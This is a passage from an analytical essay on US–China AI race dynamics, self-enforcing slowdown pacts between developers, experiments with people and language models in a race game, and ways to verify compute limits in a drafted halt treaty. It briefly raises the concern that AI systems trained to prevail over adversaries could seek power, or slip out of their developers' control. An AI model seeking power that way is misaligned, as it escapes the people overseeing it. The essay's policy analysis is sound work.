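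MAIM would also weaken over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers match today's frontier models without huge data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. If defenders also learned to resist hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to attack, and a state might fire them at a data centre because of faulty intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that MAIM could hold for some years, until states moved to a system they could verify. They see it as a route to enforceable agreements, since wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt that nobody can enforce.

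### The case against racing

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts the assumptions behind a race and argues that they make racing self-defeating. States have reason to race only if they know superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. If capabilities rose gradually, rivals could keep pace or interfere in time, so the advantage has to come from a sudden leap that overcomes even nuclear deterrence. The prospect of such a leap gives rivals a strong motive to attack before it happens. The leap also leaves researchers little time to develop methods of control, and lets whoever runs the project overpower their own country's institutions.

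Katzke and Futerman then ask how the United States could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might try to keep its project secret, but the electricity use, supply chains and researchers would be hard to hide. China might believe it could win, which would discourage an attack but would also mean the race was close, leaving no safety buffer. China would keep up if its spies could steal the project's work, and would have more reason to attack if they couldn't.

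This is a strong objection to the lead strategy, but Katzke and Futerman may overstate the risk of war. They cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict, though players in a game have far less to lose than governments do. From 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union did not attack it. Soviet spies had already obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb. China might also prefer theft to an attack that could start a nuclear war. Theft would be far better than war, but the United States would still lose much of its lead.

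Katzke and Futerman also show why a government might race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it races, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will race. But if a pact or a credible threat cut the chance of a Chinese system to below 10%, holding back would be the better choice, even though neither could rule out such a system.

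*The Manhattan Trap* gives each side 10 points if both show restraint, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for being left behind. By the same calculation as for the assurance game, restraint is better if the chance that the rival holds back exceeds one ninth. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs of 5, 1, 3 and 0, in the same order, that chance has to exceed one third.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach those payoffs in stages. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, lower the value of mutual racing because of its risks, and lower the lone racer's payoff to 3 because dominance is uncertain. Mutual restraint is also worth 3 at that stage, so racing is still never the worse choice. Restraint becomes the better response to a rival's restraint only when they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, arguing that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. Someone who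 doubts that cooperation would work could accept every earlier step and still prefer to race.

They also argue that a country that races may start the race it fears. In 2025, they noted that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many frontier models had public weights. They cited research that found no good evidence of a Chinese race to artificial general intelligence. Brundage and Werner likewise warn that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it might cut corners on safety, merge its AI companies into a national champion or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan.

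Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more confident about cooperation than about deterrence, which they think could buy time but might also lead to war. They also worry that states would train AI systems to prevail over an adversary, which could encourage those systems to seek power.

### The size of the lead

In April 2025 Brundage and Werner wrote that Chinese laboratories usually matched the best American systems some months later, and that the gap had narrowed. Wildeford and Delaney also thought the United States and China were probably only months apart. These estimates are well over a year old and concern model quality. Anthropic's claim that democracies have a substantial lead is about compute, where the gap could be much wider.

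The size of the lead affects the earlier break-even calculation, which put the risk of catastrophe at 30% in a race, 10% under a pact that holds and 45% after a pact collapses. The table assumes that a leader spends its whole lead on safety and that each month removes 8% of the remaining danger, as in Gan's model. The last column shows how likely a pact must be to hold for it to be the safer choice.

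| Lead spent on safety | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of holding that a pact would need |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 43% |
| 3 months | 23% | 62% |
| 6 months | 18% | 77% |
| 12 months | 11% | 97% |
| 24 months | 4% | No pact would be safer |

These figures make the lead strategy look safer than it is. The calculation is based on a leader that knows exactly how far ahead it is, loses nothing to theft and can stop careless followers afterwards. It also counts the whole 30% risk as something safety research can reduce, although part of that risk is war. If trying to stay ahead added five percentage points to the risk of war, a three-month lead would leave a total risk of about 28%, and a pact would need only a 48% chance of holding to match that.

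A lead of a few months could also represent a larger gap in capability if AI speeds up AI research. At ten times the present pace, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at today's speed. The leader's system might then be far enough ahead to give rivals a real reason to attack, but the leader's safety researchers would still have only three months to work on it, unless AI sped up their research too.

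## Whether self-interested rivals would keep an agreement

Members of a pact have to trust one another to keep it, unlike a country that relies on its lead. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and asks why two companies that say they want to slow down find it so hard.

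The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game give only part of the answer because each player chooses once, whereas AI companies can watch one another and change course. Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allows for this and comes closest to the pacing that Amodei proposes.

### A race past a safety threshold

Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety researchers and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard lasts until the threshold catches up, even if both firms pause in the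 meantime. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *b*. If both race, profits grow at *a* − *b*. If both pace, progressing at a fraction *g* of racing speed, profits grow at *g*(*a* − *b*). Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) to profit growth, and is worth the danger only if the hazard is lower than this gain. A firm that races while its rival keeps pacing adds more, (1 − *g*)*a*, because it gains from its own extra progress without extra harm from its rival's.

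These two quantities are the cutoffs between the model's three regions. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1.0. If the hazard rises as the leader moves further past the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

The table shows one example from each region, with future profits discounted at a rate of 3. It assumes for now that each firm picks a speed at the start and keeps it. A firm is then worth 100 divided by (3 + hazard − growth of profit), where the hazard is zero if both firms pace.

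| Hazard | Both pace | Firm races alone | Firm paces alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40.0 | 55.6 | 30.3 | 43.5 |
| 0.9 | 40.0 | 41.7 | 25.6 | 34.5 |
| 1.2 | 40.0 | 37.0 | 23.8 | 31.3 |

At a hazard of 0.3, the firms prefer a race to a pact. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm would gain by changing its own plan. No equilibrium in that range keeps two level firms pacing along the threshold forever. A firm that races gets at least the value of a race, whatever its rival does. The public might still want the firms to slow down, because the firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted everyone else's losses.

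At 0.9, the payoffs in the table form a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms do better if they both pace than if they both race, but each would choose to race if it treated its rival's speed as fixed. If the firms can respond to each other, however, pacing together and racing together are both equilibria at any value between the two cutoffs.

At 1.2, a firm has no reason to race against a rival that paces, even if that rival would never retaliate. With fixed speeds this is an assurance game, so two firms would still race if each expected the other to. When firms can change speed, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. A firm slightly ahead and exactly at the threshold would gain by slowing to the safe speed for a while, because neither firm would then be past the threshold.

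### The threat to resume racing

In the middle region, a firm can hold its rival to the pact without a court or regulator by threatening to race forever if the rival ever breaks it. If each firm sees the other's speed immediately, a firm that breaks the pact gets no head start. At a hazard of 0.9, it ends up in a race worth 34.5, when keeping the pact would have been worth 40. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that will race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms can sustain permanent pacing exactly when it is worth at least as much to them as a permanent race.

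The threat is weak near the lower cutoff. At a hazard of 0.6, a race is worth 38.5, so a firm that destroys the pact loses only about 4% of its value. An executive who slightly underestimated the danger, or who cared about being first, might accept that loss.

Punishing a breach also hurts the firm that does the punishing. Both firms would usually do better to forgive the breach and start pacing again, and a firm that expects forgiveness is less deterred from breaking the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh describe another arrangement, which does not rely on punishment. Whichever firm is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits, provided that waiting is worth more to the leader than racing on. A firm that breaks the agreement therefore gains only a temporary lead.

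That arrangement would be hard to use between the United States and China because the leader would have to let the follower catch up. Amodei, by contrast, wants American companies to slow down by no more than their lead and wants export controls to preserve that lead. The arrangement is more plausible within the United States, because a ceiling on the largest training runs would have much the same effect.

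An agreement to pause also works only if the firms begin early enough. If two equally advanced firms have already passed the threshold and the hazard is a constant 0.9, they would rather pause than race only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If the hazard is 0.6, the limit is about 0.04 units. With a longer wait, the danger they endure and the growth they give up outweigh the benefit of reaching safety. In the model, firms therefore have a selfish reason to agree before their systems are far beyond what anyone can control.

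Two firms in the middle region can end up racing even if both would prefer pacing, because neither can bring about a pact by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader slows to the safe speed until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing. The leader's payoff is 34.0, compared with 34.5 if it had raced from the beginning.

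The leader loses little by finding out what the rival will do. If the rival had agreed to pace once it caught up, the leader would have received 37.0. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks the chance of the rival agreeing is more than about 17%. This figure depends on the small gap between the firms in the example, but it suggests that a leading company doesn't need much trust in its rivals to slow down first.

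### Hidden progress

AI companies often have better models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by keeping a firm's new capability hidden for a time *L*, until the firm deploys it and it begins to earn profits and create risk. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can detect the racing. The rival can then race too, but only at the same top speed, so it never closes the gap.

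For a constant hazard λ, breaking the pact in secret is worth

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*kL*))/*k* + e^(−*kL*)/(*k* + *b*(1 − *g*)), where *k* = *r* + λ − *a* + *bg*

and *r* is the discount rate. The first term covers the period before the rival finds out, and the second covers the race that follows. Pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)), or 0.40 with the numbers used so far, so the pact holds as long as *B*(*L*) is no greater than 0.40.

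At a hazard of 0.6, *k* is 2.1 and the pact can hold with a lag of up to about 0.09 units of time. At 0.9, *k* is 2.4 and the limit is about 0.61. These limits are calculated from the formula and don't appear in the paper. The limit grows without bound as the hazard approaches 1.0, and above 1.0 firms can sustain pacing with any lag. Below 0.5, they can't sustain it however short the lag. When progress is hidden, two firms that expect each other to race can also do so in equilibrium at any level of risk.

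A unit of time in the model has no fixed length. If it were a year, a discount rate of 3 would mean that companies valued next year's profits at only 5% of this year's. If it were ten years, the discount rate would be a more ordinary 30% a year, the hazards would be 6% and 9% a year, and the tolerable lags would be almost 11 months and about six years. But a racing company's own progress would then raise its profits by only 20% a year, which is far too slow for the AI industry. The example is therefore better evidence that the tolerable lag rises steeply with the danger than of how long the lag would be.

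Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators like METR's could shorten the lag by tracking a company's internal research. If Anthropic's competitors matched its offer of desks and badges to outsiders, each company could then learn sooner that another had started to race, and each would have less reason to try. The model makes hidden work look safer than it is because it leaves out the harm a system can do before its release, while its developer is testing or using it.

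### How much trust a firm needs

So far each firm has known that its rival means to keep the pact. Suppose instead that the rival might be racing from the start. The firm can either pace until it sees a breach and then race, or race immediately. Using the same numbers as before, the table shows how likely the rival must be to keep the pact for pacing to be the better plan.

| Lag before a breach is visible | Hazard 0.6 | Hazard 0.9 |
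|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 39% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 74% | 25% |
| 0.25 | No level of trust is enough | 71% |
| 0.50 | No level of trust is enough | 94% |

A firm that can detect a breach almost at once hardly needs to trust its rival, because it loses little before it can respond. If detection is slow, the firm needs to be nearly certain that its rival will comply. Trust and fast detection can therefore partly substitute for each other, and a firm needs less of both when the danger from AI is greater.

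*Racing to Ruin* examines trust more formally, in a model where a firm that stops can never restart and only further development is dangerous. If both firms are known to be rational and can see each other perfectly, they stop no later than the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival advanced no further. A firm can stop there knowing that its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

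Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a type that will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

When trust is moderate, better visibility into rivals' work can make firms less willing to stop. A firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to keep going until it sees that happen, and if both do this, neither stops. Fast enough detection removes this problem, because the rival would respond to a stop so quickly that waiting gains nothing. Firms could also avoid some of it by agreeing on a common date to slow down, though each would still have to believe that the others would keep to it.

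### What the model takes for granted

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh say that their result for perfect visibility extends to any number of firms, but trust is harder with more rivals because one firm racing past the threshold endangers everyone. If a company has four rivals and is 90% sure that each will keep the pact, independently of the others, the chance that all four will keep it is only 66%.

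In the model, safety also advances at a steady rate without anyone paying for it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, while checking the results depends on scarce human time. Companies then gain by deploying systems that nobody has properly checked, and much of the resulting risk falls on others.

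Faster safety work makes a pact easier to keep because firms give up less growth by pacing. If racing companies neglected safety research and *g* fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the cutoffs would rise to 0.8 and 1.6, and firms facing a hazard of 0.6 could no longer sustain a pact. If they funded enough research to raise *g* to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the same firms could pace without threatening each other. In Gan's model, pooling safety research reduced the danger far less than a common limit on speed did. Pooling might help more than that if it also made such a limit easier to sustain.

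*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers a rival theory in which the agreement would fail, because the advantage goes to whoever moves first and fear of a common disaster doesn't slow the race, however patient the players are. Fudenberg and Koh find that patience helps when the hazard rises as firms move further past the threshold, because patient firms care more about the dangerous later stages of a race. The two theories differ mainly on whether a firm can respond in time. A firm can respond to a breach before it becomes decisive if capability grows in visible steps, but the threat to resume racing would come too late if one secret deployment could decide the outcome.

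### The race game with people

Even when economists can prove that a firm would gain by keeping a pact, its executives may not behave as the proof assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports a test of how people behave in a race. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in the race game described earlier and could see the opponent's previous choice and both players' progress. The prize of 100 points was worth £2.

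The researchers set the maximum risk of losing everything at 10%, 60% or 90%. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, and one who chose the unsafe option in half the rounds faced half the maximum. The table shows the share of safe choices from the second round on and what each player could expect if both always chose the same option.

| Maximum risk | Safe choices | Expected points if both are always safe | Expected points if both are never safe |
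|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 44% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 44% | 59 | 7 |

At the highest risk, mutual safety was worth more than eight times as much as mutual recklessness, yet players chose safety less than half the time. Their choices may have been rational. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, playing one unsafe round at the 90% level carries a 10% risk and wins the whole prize, for an expected score of about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout and tying. A pact in such a race would have to prevent small breaches as well as large ones.

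Before collecting the data, Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's taste for gambling would affect how safely they played. Neither prediction held. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose the unsafe option more often. That difference is less reliable, though, because the researchers recruited this group separately and a much larger share of its players came from South Africa.

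The strongest pattern was that players copied each other. After an opponent's unsafe choice, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were more than twice as high, which is equivalent to a rise in probability from 50% to about 70%, for example. Fudenberg and Koh's threat depends on this kind of response, but in the experiment copying also helped unsafe play spread.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind clearly predicted an unsafe choice only when both players had chosen safety in the previous round, and only in the version of the analysis that accounted for each player's first move. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone bases policy on them.

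Players could not communicate or make any commitment, so the experiment did not measure the effect of a pact. Domingos and Han leave commitment, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to future work. Their results describe the behaviour a pact would have to change, but in a game where a player's recklessness could ruin only that player.

### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Domingos and Han, with a group based mainly in Vietnam, published a study of language models playing the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. People chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time. Several of the models were small, cheap versions, although the paper's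 full title uses the word "frontier".

Claude Opus 5 behaved most like the rational player of economic theory. It almost always chose the unsafe option when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Domingos and Han's simplified model of how strategies spread through a population, built for the original experiment, predicts a similar drop in unsafe play, from 99% at the lowest risk to 2% at the highest. Human players showed no similar drop. They varied far more from one another than the AI models did, and their measured taste for risk barely predicted their choices.

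The instructions affected the models' choices much more than the game did. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company asked a language model whether to keep a pact, the answer might mostly reflect the attitude the company had written into the question.

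The models may not have understood the game either. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a different, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Its choices could also change when the letters P and Q replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", and the effect depended on which letter stood for safety. Larger models would probably do better, but a low rate of unsafe choices is not by itself evidence that a model has weighed the risk.

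These games can test assumptions that theorists would otherwise take for granted. People do seem to answer recklessness with recklessness, which the threat to resume racing depends on, but they respond less to the size of the risk than the three regions imply. A game for £2 among anonymous strangers cannot show how a board of directors would treat a pact it had signed publicly, with billions of dollars and perhaps its own survival at stake. It also cannot show whether governments would behave like companies.

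A more useful experiment would let players sign a pact, make a disaster ruin both of them, and vary how long a breach stayed hidden. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that pacts would survive longer delays in detection when the danger was greater. If players still ignored the danger in this experiment, pacts would need quick detection or outside penalties even where, in theory, self-interest should be enough.

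### Whether developers agree about the risk

Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard, but real developers have to estimate it. If their estimates differ, a pact can fail even when each is honest and inspection is perfect. Suppose one company estimates the hazard at 0.9 and another at 0.3. The first expects 40 from a pact and 34.5 from a race. The second expects 40 from a pact and 43.5 from a race, so it would prefer to race, and a threat to resume racing would not keep it in the pact.

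A penalty could still keep the second company in the agreement, but it would have to exceed 3.5 points, or about 8% of what that company expects to earn from a race. Developers who agree that the danger is high may be able to rely on mutual threats, while those who disagree about the danger probably need a government to impose fines or withhold chips. If they all agreed that the danger was low, they would have no selfish reason to sign, and only a law could slow them down.

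Public statements are poor evidence of what developers believe. A company may sound calm because it wants to race, or alarmed because it hopes regulation will hold back its competitors. Hassabis and Amodei gave up nothing by saying in January that they would welcome a pause if everyone joined it. In the July statement, employees of the leading companies didn't say how large they think the risk is.

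Each developer could give more information by telling its outside evaluators, before a test, which results would make it slow down, for how long, and what it would do if a competitor carried on. If the companies gave similar answers and acted on them, their estimates of the danger would probably be close enough for a self-enforcing pact. They would also need to estimate how fast safety research is advancing and how far their private models are ahead of their public ones, because in the theoretical model the same hazard can support a pact or rule one out depending on those two numbers.

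## Whether cheating could be detected

A threat to resume racing can deter a member from breaching the pact only if the other members would find out. What they have to look for depends on the pact.

| Kind of pact | What members must check | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Whether anyone has kept an accident quiet | Embedded evaluators, whistleblowers |
| Common standards | Whether staff follow the safety rules, and whether the released model is the one that passed the tests | Embedded evaluators, tests on secured computers |
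| Pacing | The size of training runs and the abilities of unreleased models | Training records, power readings, devices on or beside chips |
| Verified halt | Whether anyone has undeclared chips, trains on declared ones or continues banned research | All of these, plus chip registers and intelligence services |
| Joint project | Whether a member runs a second project at home | Chip registers, staff interviews, intelligence services |

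No device on a chip would reveal that a company had skipped a safety review, so checking whether companies share information and follow common standards depends mainly on people with access to their offices. Checking agreements to slow or halt development depends more on measuring computing, which is easier for outsiders because computing takes up space and uses electricity.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), identifies four ways to cheat with large numbers of chips. A member can lie about what its declared chips did, or describe their work truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule. It can also run extra work on declared chips, or use chips that the other members don't know about.

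A sensible cheat will choose the method that is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 90% of cheating on declared chips but only 40% of cheating on hidden ones, a sensible cheat would use hidden chips and be caught about 40% of the time. Better audits of declared data centres would not raise that rate.

### The methods and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which might eventually detect all four kinds of cheating by itself. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence services. Governments have long experience with all three and could start using them soon.

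Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a breach when more people know about it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each member of a team that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret breach, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. For a team of 20 it would be only about 18%, and a government could choose those 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely. As AI systems take over more of the research, smaller teams will be able to do the same work, so whistleblowers may become less useful as the danger grows.

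Two more layers use devices beside the chips. A network tap copies a sample of the data that passes between chips, and inspectors check whether it fits the work the owner declared. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. Power meters and similar sensors are simpler, and inspectors use their readings to estimate how much computing the chips did, then subtract the declared work. But if the estimate had a 2% margin of error in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the owner could hide the work of 2,000 chips.

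Inspectors also have to confirm that the declared work really happened. The owner gives them its training records, including copies of the model saved during training, and the inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether they get nearly the same results. A cheat might be able to forge records that pass this test, and researchers don't yet have a complete defence.

The sixth layer, security features inside the chips, could give the most exact picture. Secure boot, for example, lets a chip start only with approved software, which could keep a signed log of the chip's work. But security researchers have often broken features of this kind. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Some chips might also need replacing, and 4 million new ones at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

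Satellite images, electricity records and financial audits can lead inspectors to a suspicious building. Baker and colleagues treat these methods as supplements because a determined state could put a data centre underground or under water. But the state would need specialised builders to do this, and one of them might reveal the project.

Several mediocre detection methods can work well together. If six methods each caught 30% of breaches independently, together they would catch 88%. The total would be lower if one trick, such as moving a small loyal team to a secret site, defeated several methods at once.

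### The drafted halt treaty

The treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows what these methods would have to achieve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform and sets three limits.

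- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only permitted techniques.

The ceiling of 10^24 training operations is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because better training methods would make a model trained at the limit more capable over time.

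Each government would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could use cameras, power readings and reruns of declared work to check what the chips were doing. If they couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

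Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. China is building its own supply chain, which inspectors would need to monitor too.

If one member suspected another of hiding something, it could request a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would need unanimous approval from an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory.

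A veto would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building. The treaty also lets a member act on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Members would normally try sanctions first and could then turn to cyberattacks, seizure of chips or, as a last resort, air strikes. They would agree in advance not to treat a justified strike as aggression. If a government's request for an inspection were vetoed, it might therefore have to choose between ignoring its suspicions and attacking on incomplete evidence.

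False alarms would make enforcing a pact more dangerous. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that could hold a secret computing cluster, and two of them do. If satellite images and power records flag 90% of the buildings with clusters and 5% of the others, inspectors will have about 52 suspected sites, about 50 of which have no cluster. If they visit 20 of these at random each year, they will have less than a 40% chance of reaching a given cluster in the first year. Good informants could shorten the list, but without them, a government that bombed a suspected site would probably hit a building with no cluster.

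### How many hidden chips would break the limit

An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations a second at a precision often used for training. In practice it might manage 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. Six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds, so in that time one chip performs

4 × 10^14 × 1.58 × 10^7 ≈ 6.3 × 10^21 operations.

A training run of 10^25 operations would therefore need about 1,600 chips for six months. A run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 would need only about 160, which would have cost roughly $5 million in 2025. The table's last column is based on how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be to find clusters of different sizes.

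| Operations in six months | Hidden chips needed | Difficulty of finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 160 | Probably high |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | Uncertain |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | Probably low |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | Low |

Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic, which would let 16 chips reach 10^24 operations in two years. At that speed, 64 chips could do it in six months. Someone could assemble those 64 chips by secretly linking four groups that are each small enough to escape registration, though the treaty forbids this.

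Chip registers would have to be extremely accurate to prevent this. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. If a register missed one in a thousand of those, about 4,000 chips would be unaccounted for, enough for 25 simultaneous training runs at the treaty's limit.

A breach of this size would not be an immediate disaster, because a run of 10^24 operations using the methods of 2025 would produce a model somewhat weaker than the best of that year. A state that wanted a decisive lead would probably need a far larger run, and inspectors would have a much better chance of finding the chips used for it. But they might not have long to find them, because a state with 16,000 hidden chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 18 days, well before the next quarterly update of the register.

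### Progress that needs few chips

Better algorithms make small breaches more dangerous by reducing the computing needed for the same work. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this amount falls by two thirds each year, close to the rate Carlsmith cites. At that rate, work that takes 160 chips today would take about 53 after one year and 18 after two. Soon afterwards, a group of chips small enough to escape registration could do it.

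A single discovery could have a similar effect without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Another advance of that size would reduce the 160 chips to about 22.

The treaty therefore restricts research as well as training. It covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods of training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for narrow purposes such as medical diagnosis.

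Restrictions on algorithm research would be the hardest part of the treaty to verify. A large training run needs a building full of chips, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it on a few ordinary computers. Inspectors could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also check the training runs that the treaty allows for unfamiliar techniques, which would suggest that someone had continued the research in secret.

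Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. Intelligence services could probably keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a talented newcomer might not be on any list. Scher and colleagues admit that a project with only a few researchers and ordinary hardware could escape notice.

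AI systems can now do some of this research themselves. The treaty concentrates on training because, in August 2025, its drafters thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption looks weaker now that Amodei has said AI contributes heavily to building the next generation. Inspectors can tell training from ordinary use fairly easily, since training requires chips to exchange far more data. But to find out whether a permitted model is being used to design its successor, they would have to look at what people ask it to do.

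A pact to limit the pace of automated research would face the same difficulty, because inspectors would need to measure how quickly a company's methods were improving. Embedded evaluators who can read internal results and talk to staff seem better suited to this than any sensor.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described a trade-off that can prevent arms control even when both sides want it. Inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may weaken the other by exposing its secrets.

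Suppose the United States will sign a pact only if it has at least a 60% chance of detecting a Chinese breach, and China values the pact at 10. Power meters would detect 30% of breaches and expose secrets worth 2 to China, so the United States would reject them. Full access to models and code would detect 90% but expose secrets worth 15, so China would reject it. If these were the only options, the two countries would sign nothing. A sealed device that detected 70% of breaches and exposed secrets worth 4 would make an agreement possible.

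The drafted treaty strongly favours transparency. A developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to show all its code and data to the coalition's technical body, which would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. The treaty allows only known techniques in these runs, which limits how much the disclosures reveal, but the data could still be valuable. Military and intelligence data centres could receive less intrusive inspections, which might persuade governments to sign but would also give them an obvious place to cheat.

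The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal check would prove that a rival is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats verification as a political problem as well as a technical one, because states may reject an agreement they cannot verify. It assesses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

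One way to reduce the trade-off is to have a computer test the secret model and output only whether it passed. The inspectors would supply the chips and guard them in a secured room, so that they could trust the result. The inspected side would guard the exits and cables, so that nothing else could leave. Even a thousand yes-or-no answers would carry only 1,000 bits, a tiny amount compared with a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

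Inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. The pilot is encouraging, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of the technology. A state inspecting its main rival would have much more reason to try than the participants in a friendly pilot.

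### Building trust into the hardware

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a small security processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could confirm what the chip had done without revealing the details, or prevent the chip from doing forbidden work.

The United States and China would each worry that the other had hidden a back door in the device's design. They could design the device together and justify every choice, or they could use two processors, one made by each side, and have the device lock itself if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would then be of little use without a matching one in the other. The case around the processors is harder to trust because engineers can't show, with the certainty of a mathematical proof, that nobody can open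 it unnoticed.

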